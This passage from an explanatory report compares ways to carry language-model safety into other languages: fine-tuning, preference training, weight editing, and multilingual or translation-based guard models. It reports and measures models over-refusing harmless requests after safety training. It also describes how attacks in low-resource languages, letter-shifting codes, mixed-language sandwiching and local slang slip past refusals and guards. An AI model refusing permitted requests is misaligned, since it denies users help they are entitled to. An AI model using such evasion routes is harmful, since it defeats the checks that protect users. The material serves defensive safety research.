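
Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, such as a refusal in Swahili. The training program adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log π(y | x)

where x is the request, y is the example answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss L falls as the answer becomes more likely.

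The examples are hard to get because native speakers are expensive to recruit for this work and many translation models refuse to translate harmful text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids these refusals by separating the dangerous words from the rest of the sentence. A request might become the template "How can I bring [item] into a concert unnoticed?", which a model will translate. Another step then fills the gap in the new language, making the request harmful with "a knife" or harmless with "a birthday cake".

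The harmless versions teach the model not to refuse every question that sounds suspicious. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million in 44 languages, and used most of them for training. They had a second model write the answers and a third check them.

Supervised fine-tuning on this data cut the average attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 15.9 to 1.7 percent on a separate test in 60 languages. The training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 4.5 to 14.1 percent and lowered accuracy on school-level maths problems from 84.0 to 67.9 percent. Safety improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. An operator might gain some safety in a language without collecting any data in it, but would need to test the model in that language to find out how much.

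### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to say, but not what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. The usual method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) ÷ π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) ÷ π₀(y₋ | x)] )

The symbols mean:

- x is the request, y₊ is the preferred answer (such as a refusal), and y₋ is the rejected one (such as harmful instructions).
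- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the harmful answer. The expression inside σ becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

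Neuwinger and colleagues used DPO as a second stage, with pairs of answers generated by the fine-tuned model. The table shows three models' scores, in percentages, on the 60-language test, MMLU (an exam-style knowledge test) and the maths problems.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Harmless refused | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
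| After DPO as well | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| After DPO as well | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| After DPO as well | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

DPO removed most of the extra refusals in Llama and Apertus, but Olmo still refused about one harmless request in five. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65 percent of the cases they checked. DPO recovered little of the lost maths ability. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general examples in their training mix were not good enough, and better ones might reduce the loss. A clinic whose chatbot calculates doses would have to fix the loss of maths ability before using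 such a model.

#### Whether English examples are enough

Preference training in English alone can restore many refusals in other languages, but the results vary with model size. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this on two Llama models whose refusals other developers had already removed. It used DPO to train the models to refuse again, with different mixtures of 12 European languages. The table shows average attack success rates in the six languages with the least data: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

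| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Every language except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on examples in more languages helped the larger model a lot. Its attack success rate in Slovenian was 19.8 percent after English-only training and 1.5 percent after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model had a lower average attack success rate after training in English alone than in all 12. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many pairs as the English one. A fairer test would have kept the total number of pairs the same.

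English-only training also made the smaller model less likely to answer in the user's own language. The share of such answers dropped by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Refusing an attacker in English does no harm, but a Slovak speaker who writes about suicide needs advice in a language she can read.

Scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than one point on average, but the smaller model wrote less fluently and less correctly in the low-resource languages after training. Every preferred answer in the data was a refusal, so the data had no examples of sensitive-sounding requests that the models should answer. Neuwinger and colleagues' data includes harmless requests, which makes it safer to copy in this respect.

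### Carrying the English safety margin to other languages

Machine-translated preference pairs often contain mistakes, and DPO learns from the mistakes too. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead used the model's own behaviour in English as the standard. They called the method multilingual reward gap optimisation. The "reward gap" measures how much more likely a model is to give a safe answer than an unsafe one:

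G = log π(y₊ | x) ÷ |y₊| − log π(y₋ | x) ÷ |y₋|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it matters because a long answer has a lower total probability just from containing more tokens, and harmful instructions are usually longer than refusals.

In the original Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In the same test of 100 requests, the attack success rate was 9 percent in English and 57 percent in Swahili. MPO trains the model to reduce

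L = (β Gₜ − G_d)² + ‖h_d − h₀‖²

averaged over the training examples. The symbols mean:

- Gₜ is the gap in the target language, such as Swahili, for the model in training.
- G_d is the gap for the same example in the dominant language, such as English, for a frozen copy of the original model.
- β is a number that scales the target gap.
- h_d is the list of activations for the English request in the model in training, h₀ is the same list in the frozen copy, and ‖h_d − h₀‖² is the squared distance between them.

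The first part pulls the Swahili gap towards the English one, and the second keeps the model's handling of English from drifting. If β is 1 and an example has the average gaps, 0.05 in Swahili and 1.58 in English, the first part starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. It falls to 0.14 if training raises the Swahili gap to 1.20, but rises again to 0.18 if training overshoots to 2.00. The first part is therefore smallest when the two gaps match, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes relatively more likely.

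Zhao and colleagues took 100 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 700 pairs with each method and tested it on MultiJail. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Language | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
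| Chinese | 20.3 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 31.8 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO barely changed the attack success rate in Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two thirds. But Zhao and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a meaningful refusal, even an irrelevant one, as a successful attack. This makes the rates higher than they would be under the usual definition, and part of the improvement may come from the model giving clear refusals where it used to write nonsense.

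MPO had little effect on general ability. Llama's average knowledge score in the six target languages fell from 45.4 to 44.7 percent, and its score on maths problems rose from 40.1 to 44.7. Neither test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so these scores don't measure over-refusal. Safety gains were smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with. Its average attack success rate fell from 11.0 to 6.8 percent, but only from 20.3 to 16.5 percent in Bengali.

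MPO depends on copying from a language in which the model already refuses well. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali as the standard instead of English, Llama's average rate rose from the original 31.9 percent to 58.2 percent. MPO could therefore spread a model's weaknesses to other languages, so an operator would first have to check that the model refuses well in English.

### Making the model process languages alike

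Another way to transfer safety training across languages is to train the model to produce similar activations for the same request in every language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an extra loss term that needs only translated requests. Nobody has to write or translate answers, so the data takes much less work to produce.

For each request, the training program takes the activations at the last token in all m languages. It passes each list through a simple transformation, scales it to length 1, and puts the m lists side by side in a table. It then calculates the table's singular values, s₁ to s_m, from largest to smallest. These numbers measure how much of the table lies along one shared direction (s₁) and how much along others. The consistency loss is

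L_cons = −log [ exp(s₁ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s₁ ÷ τ) + … + exp(s_m ÷ τ)) ]

where τ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss favours the largest value. The total loss is

L = L_safety + λ L_cons

where L_safety is an ordinary safety loss in one language, such as DPO in English, and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss.

Suppose there are two languages and τ is 1. If their activations point in perpendicular directions, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the activations point in the same direction, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss is 0.22. Training lowers the loss by aligning the activations across languages, so what the model learns about refusing in English should apply to other languages.

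Bu and colleagues tested the method in English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. They compared it with existing methods, including MPO, and added the loss to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two other preference methods. They report that safety in the other languages rose to roughly the English level, with less variation between languages and little loss of general ability.

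They also measured agreement, the share of language pairs in which the model reacts to a request in the same way. If a model refuses a request in nine of ten languages, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so agreement is 80 percent. A model that answers harmfully in all ten languages scores 100 percent, so an operator should look at agreement only alongside the attack success rate.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another method, in which the model serves as its own teacher. The method was tested in ten languages, only four of which were in the training data. It improved safety in the other six and preserved the model's general ability, while the comparison methods left safety inadequate in Swahili and Javanese.

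### Editing a few weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them, which may explain part of the lost ability. If safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, developers can change only those.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) presents a method that edits a model's weights without further training. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the method first finds the weights most responsible for safe behaviour in a high-resource language. It then calculates, in one step, a change that makes harmful requests in low-resource languages activate the same safety behaviour. In eight languages, on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, it lowered the success rate of attacks with a negligible effect on reasoning.

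Lemofouet and colleagues describe two similar methods. Shin and Hwang (2026) copied whole layers from a model that is safe in a high-resource language into one specialised in a low-resource language. Soteria, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in a given language. Attention heads are the parts of a model that relate the words in a text to one another.

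Another option is to train only the important weights. *One Anchor for All* (2026) did this for models that process images as well as text, using only English safety data. On a Llama model, the average attack success rate in six languages fell from 24.0 to 5.9 percent in one test setting and from 14.7 to 2.8 percent in the other. Training this small set of weights gave better safety across ten languages than training the whole model.

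### When training makes a model less safe

Teaching a model to copy safe answers can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried distillation, in which a smaller "student" model imitates a stronger "teacher". They sent about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small models on its answers. They then tested the students on MultiJail, which includes Swahili and Javanese, two languages that were not in the training data.

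All three students had higher attack success rates afterwards, although the small rise for Llama could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the increases came from what they called boundary answers, in which o1-mini neither simply refused nor gave harmful help, such as a careful discussion of a controversial historical event. Another model classified about a third of the answers as boundary answers. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues trained the students only on simple refusals.

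| Student | Original | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Filtering made Llama and Qwen safer than the originals, but Gemma was still more than twice as easy to attack as before. Even with the filtered data, all three students lost 4 to 9 percentage points on maths problems. The filter also reduced the amount of training data, so the boundary answers may not account for the whole difference.

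Some of the increase in unsafe answers came from Qwen's improved language skills. Before training, 87 percent of its answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. After training, that share fell, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much.

Training a model to copy another model's answers can work. When Neuwinger and colleagues did this, attack success fell sharply. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they had a separate model check the answers and mixed in harmless requests and general instructions. Either difference could explain the better result, but no one has tested them side by side.

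Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who fine-tuned safe models on new or invented languages using only benign text. The models became less safe, possibly because learning the new language disturbed what they had learned about refusing. A developer that improves a model's Haitian Creole with ordinary news articles should therefore repeat safety tests in every language the model supports, including English.

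### Harms that translated examples miss

An English safety dataset covers the dangers that English speakers thought to include. Translating it into Hausa won't add a rat poison sold only in northern Nigeria, or the name of a local extremist group. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite Shukla and colleagues (2026), who showed that when a harm depends on a combination of elements, its meaning often changes in translation.

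Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of local detail by filling some templates with real groups, events and institutions from each culture. With the rest of the wording unchanged, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that worked in at least one version, 40 to 45 percent worked in both, and roughly a quarter worked only with local details, so a test with generic versions alone would have missed them.

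A language model chose the local details, so they may not be the ones that matter most to people in each place. Experts who spoke the languages rated the requests 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but they covered only 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two raters per language. The details would also have to come from someone who knows the subject, such as a Creole-speaking nurse who could list the folk remedies her patients give to children and the names they use for them.

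### The cost of native-speaker data

The time native speakers must spend depends on the method. For illustration, the table assumes that a Creole speaker needs five minutes to write and check each example. It applies that figure to the amount of data three of the studies used for one language, although two of them used machine translation or generation rather than native speakers.

| Method | Examples per language | Working time |
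|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the signal (Aziz and colleagues) | 64 requests | 5 hours |
| MPO (Zhao and colleagues) | 100 pairs | 8 hours |
| DPO on 12 languages | 2,889 pairs | 241 hours |

At these rates, a clinic could pay for the first two but might hesitate to fund six weeks of full-time work for the third. Writing harmful requests is also unpleasant, and the clinic would need more examples for testing.

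More training data doesn't always give better results. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project by Paul and colleagues (2025) in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Zhao and colleagues found that large amounts of translated data could make some methods less effective. An operator with a small budget should therefore spend it on having people check a modest number of examples. Pairs of good and bad answers are harder to collect than single answers. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Lim and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't need pairs for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and reduced toxic answers by 99 percent.

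### Who can make these repairs

All of these repairs require reading the model's activations or editing its weights. The developer of a closed model can do both, but a customer who uses the model through an API can do neither. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which methods to offer. Otherwise, the customer can only test the model, report failures and ask for better support.

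An operator that runs an open model can use every method described here. Strengthening the signal needs the least data and leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can switch it off if it causes trouble. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need more examples and computing power, but free software exists for both. MPO, consistency training and weight editing are newer, and an operator would probably need a specialist to set them up.

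Open weights don't help much if the model barely knows the language. The usual remedy is further pretraining on a large amount of text, which few operators can afford and which could weaken refusals again. A clinic in that position would do better to choose a different model.

Suppose the Miami clinic runs Llama 3.1 8B and wants to accept Haitian Creole. Its nurse could write 64 requests in a day, and a contractor could use them to check whether the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If it does, MPO or strengthening the signal is worth trying. If it doesn't, more refusal examples may achieve little until the model understands Creole better. In either case, the clinic would need to test the repaired model on new requests, including harmless questions about doses, and repeat the tests in English and Spanish.

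## Screening and supporting more languages instead of rejecting them

An operator that uses a closed model cannot change how the model refuses, but it can screen inputs and outputs with a guard model that covers more languages, or translate each message into English and screen the translation. An operator that runs an open model but can't afford to retrain it can also look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. All these designs let people write in their own language, but they work much better in some languages than in others. Where errors would be too dangerous, the operator can restrict part of the service rather than all of it.

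### Guard models trained on many languages

A guard model's miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The detection rate is 100 percent minus the miss rate.

Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, built a guard for ten languages: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They started with a chat model for Southeast Asian languages and trained it to answer "safe" or "unsafe". To keep the training cheap, they froze each of the model's original tables of weights, W, and trained only two thin tables, A and B, whose product they added to it:

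W_new = W + AB

For a square table with 3,584 rows and columns, A and B together hold about 57,000 numbers, compared with 12.8 million in W. The whole job ran on a computer with two consumer graphics cards.

Shan and colleagues machine-translated 29,604 English prompts into the other nine languages, trained SEALGuard on 5 percent of the resulting dataset and tested it on 266,444 prompts. SEALGuard detected 97.2 percent of the harmful prompts, compared with 49 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 31 percent for OpenAI's moderation service. SEALGuard's precision was 98.9 percent, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent.

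The guard would probably perform worse in real use than in these tests. The harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions and the harmful ones from safety datasets, so the guard could do well partly by recognising the style of each source. Few of the harmless prompts would have resembled a parent's question about an overdose. The training and test prompts also came from the same sources and were translated with the same program. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a guard for Singapore that performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data. The developers used local categories of harm and text mixing Singlish with other languages, and their guard outperformed commercial moderation services on 17 tests.

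#### PolyGuard and HaloGuard 2.0

PolyGuard is a guard for 17 languages, mostly European but including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.91 million examples. They also released a test, PolyGuardPrompts, which other developers now use to compare guards. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the test consists of human-checked machine translations from English and real multilingual conversations. On this test, PolyGuard's F1 is 87.1 for detecting harmful requests but 74.1 for detecting harmful answers.

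A newer guard does better on answers, with an F1 of 83.1 for its multilingual version. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes the model, which dates from November 2026 and scores an answer token by token as the chat model writes it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway. The multilingual version has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about a million conversations from PolyGuard's training data.

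The table shows its error rates by language group. The last two columns apply those rates to a hypothetical service that gives 10,000 answers in each group, 100 of them harmful.

| Language group | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 95 | 465 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 94 | 515 |
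| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 93 | 614 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 93 | 594 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 88 | 990 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 78 | 1,267 |

In Hindi, the guard would stop about 16 harmless answers for every harmful one. A patient asking about medicine in Hindi would lose good answers more often than an English speaker and still have less protection. The test contains many provocative requests, so ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms. But Lenin and colleagues generated some of the training data from the guard's failures on this test, so its scores may be better than they would be on new text.

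Spanish had the highest F1 of all 17 languages, at 88.4, so the Miami clinic could use this guard for its Spanish service with some confidence. It could not do the same for Haitian Creole, which is not among the 17. The multilingual version also can't flag a harmful answer of only one or two tokens. If the mother asked whether her son could have another dose and the chatbot wrongly answered "yes", the guard would pass it. Because the chatbot shows its answer as it writes, a reader may also see the start of a harmful passage before the guard stops it. The operator can prevent this by holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

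Screening adds little delay. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, or about 74 milliseconds for a 200-token answer, when one high-end graphics processor checks 64 answers at once. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports about 33 milliseconds per text for another recent guard, trained on 12 languages.

#### How the guards do on harder text

Independent tests on unfamiliar text give much worse results. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, whose developers report coverage of 119 languages. Native speakers had written or checked the hate-speech tests, which covered 11 languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to object to it.

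| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Italian | 59.1% | 1.4% | 26.1% | 11.4% |
| Dutch | 58.9% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 10.0% |
| Polish | 63.9% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Portuguese | 63.6% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 12.3% |
| Spanish | 63.5% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 9.3% |
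| French | 63.0% | 5.0% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| German | 65.4% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Mandarin | 61.2% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

PolyGuard caught most of the hateful statements by flagging well over half of all statements. A fairer measure is the AUC, which shows how well a guard separates hateful statements from the others. PolyGuard's AUC was 0.87 in English, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. Native speakers who labelled the same statements reached 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi on a comparable measure, so people could tell the difference. Qwen3Guard's larger version did much better than its smallest one in nine languages but hardly better in these two. An operator that pays for a larger guard may therefore improve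 the service for other users but do little for speakers of Arabic and romanised Hindi, whom it already protects worst.

Both guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, and these statements are unusually difficult. The rates would be lower on a clinic's messages. But PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so an operator can't assume that a guard works in a language because the vendor lists it. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests was 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts but 0.52 on RTP-LX. Part of the gap may come from a different definition of harm, since RTP-LX counts rude and insulting text that many guards are meant to allow.

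Operators that run their own tests need enough examples per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a guard had the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst language by chance. With about 200 examples per language, a tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting one language that is truly 10 points worse, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 examples per language.

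### Reading the chat model's internal activity

OmniGuard checks requests using the activations that the chat model produces anyway, so it doesn't have to process every message from scratch as a separate guard model does. Unlike the methods that strengthen a model's refusals, it does not change the activations. It only reports whether a request looks harmful, and the operator decides how to respond.

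Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, first looked for a layer of the model in which a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. They measured the similarity of two lists of activations by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each layer's score is

U = average cosine of translated pairs − average cosine of unrelated pairs

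Suppose English sentences and their Swahili translations have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 in one layer, while unrelated sentences have 0.3. The layer's score is the difference, 0.5. A layer in which all sentences look alike might have averages of 0.9 and 0.85, for a score of only 0.05, because its high similarity has little to do with meaning.

For Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, layer 57 of 81 scored best. Verma and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over all the tokens in a request and trained a small classifier to label the request harmful or harmless. They needed only 2,800 English examples, which they machine-translated. The full test covered 53 natural languages and 20 codes, such as shifting every letter along the alphabet. They trained the classifier on about half of these.

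| Text | OmniGuard | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 88.3% | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| Low-resource languages | 85.6% | 79.2% | 75.8% |
| Codes | 73.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% |

OmniGuard was more accurate than PolyGuard except in high-resource languages. In languages and codes missing from its training, OmniGuard still averaged 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 75.1 percent for a version of PolyGuard that Verma and colleagues had trained further on the same languages.

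These rates are a poor measure of false alarms, because several of the test sets, including MultiJail, contain only harmful requests. On a translated set of online comments that includes harmless ones, OmniGuard scored 76.7 percent, slightly below PolyGuard's 78.3. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on harmless messages from its own users before using OmniGuard to block anything.

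OmniGuard's main advantage is speed. It checked 520 requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with 410 seconds for PolyGuard on the same machine, though OmniGuard's time leaves out the chat model's own processing. OmniGuard works only with open models and depends on the chat model understanding the language. It tended to be less accurate in languages where Llama was worse at telling positive from negative reviews. The 53 languages include Zulu and Swahili but not Haitian Creole or Hausa.

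### Translating first and screening in English

English has the best guards, so an operator can translate every message into English and screen the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A detector identifies the language of the message.
2. English messages go straight to an English guard.
3. A translation model puts other messages into English and sends the result to the same guard.
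4. The guard writes a short explanation and labels the message safe or unsafe.

A wrong language label does less damage here than under an allowlist, because the system still screens the message. But if the detector mistakes dialectal English for Danish, the system will translate it from Danish, and the guard may then screen nonsense.

X-Guard was right 97.2 percent of the time in English and 70.4 percent of the time across 132 languages. Most of the difference must come from translation, since the guard always classifies English text and the test used translations of the same 500 texts. The translation model scored 39.7 on a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation in the languages it originally supported, and 19.1 in those that Upadhayay and Behzadan added.

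Translation didn't always help, even in well-resourced languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard, which translates text before screening it, with Llama Guard 3, which reads the original. X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and Llama Guard was more accurate in Italian, Spanish and French. X-Guard's largest lead was in Hindi (85.0 against 72.8 percent), and Llama Guard's was in French (87.2 against 70.4 percent). X-Guard used a fairly small translation program, so a better one might have reversed some of these results.

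#### Translation compared with multilingual classifiers

Bell and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Translate, then Detect*, testing 27 combinations of translation programs and toxicity classifiers on ten human-labelled collections of real online comments in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first with the best combination separated toxic from harmless comments better than the best available classifier that read the original comments and had not been trained on that kind of data.

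There were more combinations with translation than without, so the best score with translation was more likely to be high by luck. But when Bell and colleagues used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages. It scored higher in only three of seven languages when the competing classifier was trained on comments like those in the test. Translation is thus a good first choice for an operator with no local data, but a classifier trained on local data is often better once the operator has some.

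Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation programs, so it may widen the gap between languages while raising the average. Still, in six of seven low-resource languages, translating the comments and running an ordinary English classifier on them was more accurate than asking a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge them.

Bell and colleagues tested insults and hate speech. Their results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests to a chatbot, because a request for help with a poisoning may contain no insults or hate speech.

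#### What translation loses

Slang and insults often have no equivalent in English, so a literal translation can turn a slur into a harmless noun or make a friendly insult sound hateful. Literal translation can also obscure local names. Shinkafar Bera is a poison whose Hausa name means "rat's rice", and an English guard that received the literal translation might classify a question about it as one about food.

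Mixed-language messages are hard to translate because most translation programs expect one source language at a time. X-Guard addresses one attack of this kind, in which someone puts a harmful question between two harmless ones in other languages, by translating each question separately. In a test with 100 such messages, half of them harmless, X-Guard classified 83 percent correctly, compared with 62 percent for Llama Guard 3. Translating questions separately wouldn't help with a single sentence that mixes two languages.

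Translation can also change the intent of a message. In the joint exercise's Malay translation, forging handwriting became copying it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a method by Ge and colleagues (2025) that, unlike ordinary translation programs, is designed to keep the harmful meaning intact when translating Singlish.

Chat models used for translation may refuse to translate the messages the guard is meant to catch. Bell and colleagues found that extra training on translation reduced refusals by Llama 3.1 8B in every language tested. It also made the whole system more accurate in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but could make it less accurate in the others. An operator could instead treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the message to a person. The operator would then need a reliable way to recognise refusals. People who checked outputs that a program had classed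 as refusals found that all the German and Thai ones were real refusals, but only 40 percent of the Levantine Arabic ones were.

Translating and checking each message adds delay and cost that neither study measured. If a clinic uses an outside translation service, it also has to send patients' messages to another company.

### When the rules themselves depend on language

Most guard models check for general kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and miss some of the most dangerous mistakes a specialised chatbot can make. For example, telling a political refugee to contact her country's embassy could expose her to persecution, even though the advice sounds helpful. Some guards therefore judge each answer against a policy that the operator writes.

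Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three such guards on advice for asylum seekers. The researchers wrote 30 questions in English and had a person check the Farsi translations. One question was whether someone's parents could use cryptocurrency to send money abroad despite the sanctions on Iran. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60 versions. Each guard then judged every answer twice, against an English policy and against a Farsi policy with the same meaning. The policy required, among other things, that answers mention regional differences and advise people to consult a professional on medical or legal matters.

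Two of the guards, FlowJudge and Glider, scored answers on five-point scales. The third used GPT-5-nano, a small general model, to decide whether an answer followed the policy. The table shows how many of each model's 60 answers received a substantially different judgement when only the language of the policy changed. For FlowJudge and Glider, this means a difference of at least two points.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
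|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | 6 | 8 | 13 |

A perfect guard would have all zeros. Glider and FlowJudge each ran only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random and would also appear if it judged the same answer twice against the same policy.

FlowJudge was the most consistent, mainly because it gave nearly everything a high score. A Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5 and its English answers 4.10. FlowJudge's averages were about 4.7 for Farsi and 4.5 for English, so an operator that relied on it would have concluded that the Farsi service was at least as good as the English one.

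Glider had the opposite bias and scored answers well below the human ratings. Its scores were closer to those ratings with the English policy than with the Farsi one in five of six comparisons. GPT-5-nano flagged 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers as violations under the English policy, but only three under the Farsi policy. The human reviewer found no violations among them.

The guards' explanations contained invented details, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it. In another case, it assumed the user was Syrian, although the question didn't mention nationality. GPT-5-nano confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer in a case about Croatian officials who wanted to search a phone. The user had mentioned buying a new phone, and the guard treated this as the chatbot's advice on evading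 the law.

The guards also approved claims they couldn't check. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long he had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the chat models gave deadlines of around 15 or 30 days, which sometimes differed between English and Farsi. FlowJudge still rated an answer fully compliant and factual. Mozilla.ai recommends writing policies with examples in each language and giving guards access to search. A charity could go further and store the deadlines in a document that its staff keep up to date, so that neither the chatbot nor the guard has to rely on training data for them.

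The experiment had only 30 questions and one human reviewer, so its exact rates are uncertain. It does show that an operator should test a guard in the languages of both the policy and the conversation, and compare the guard's judgements with a human speaker's, not only with each other.

### Warning, asking, handing over and limiting

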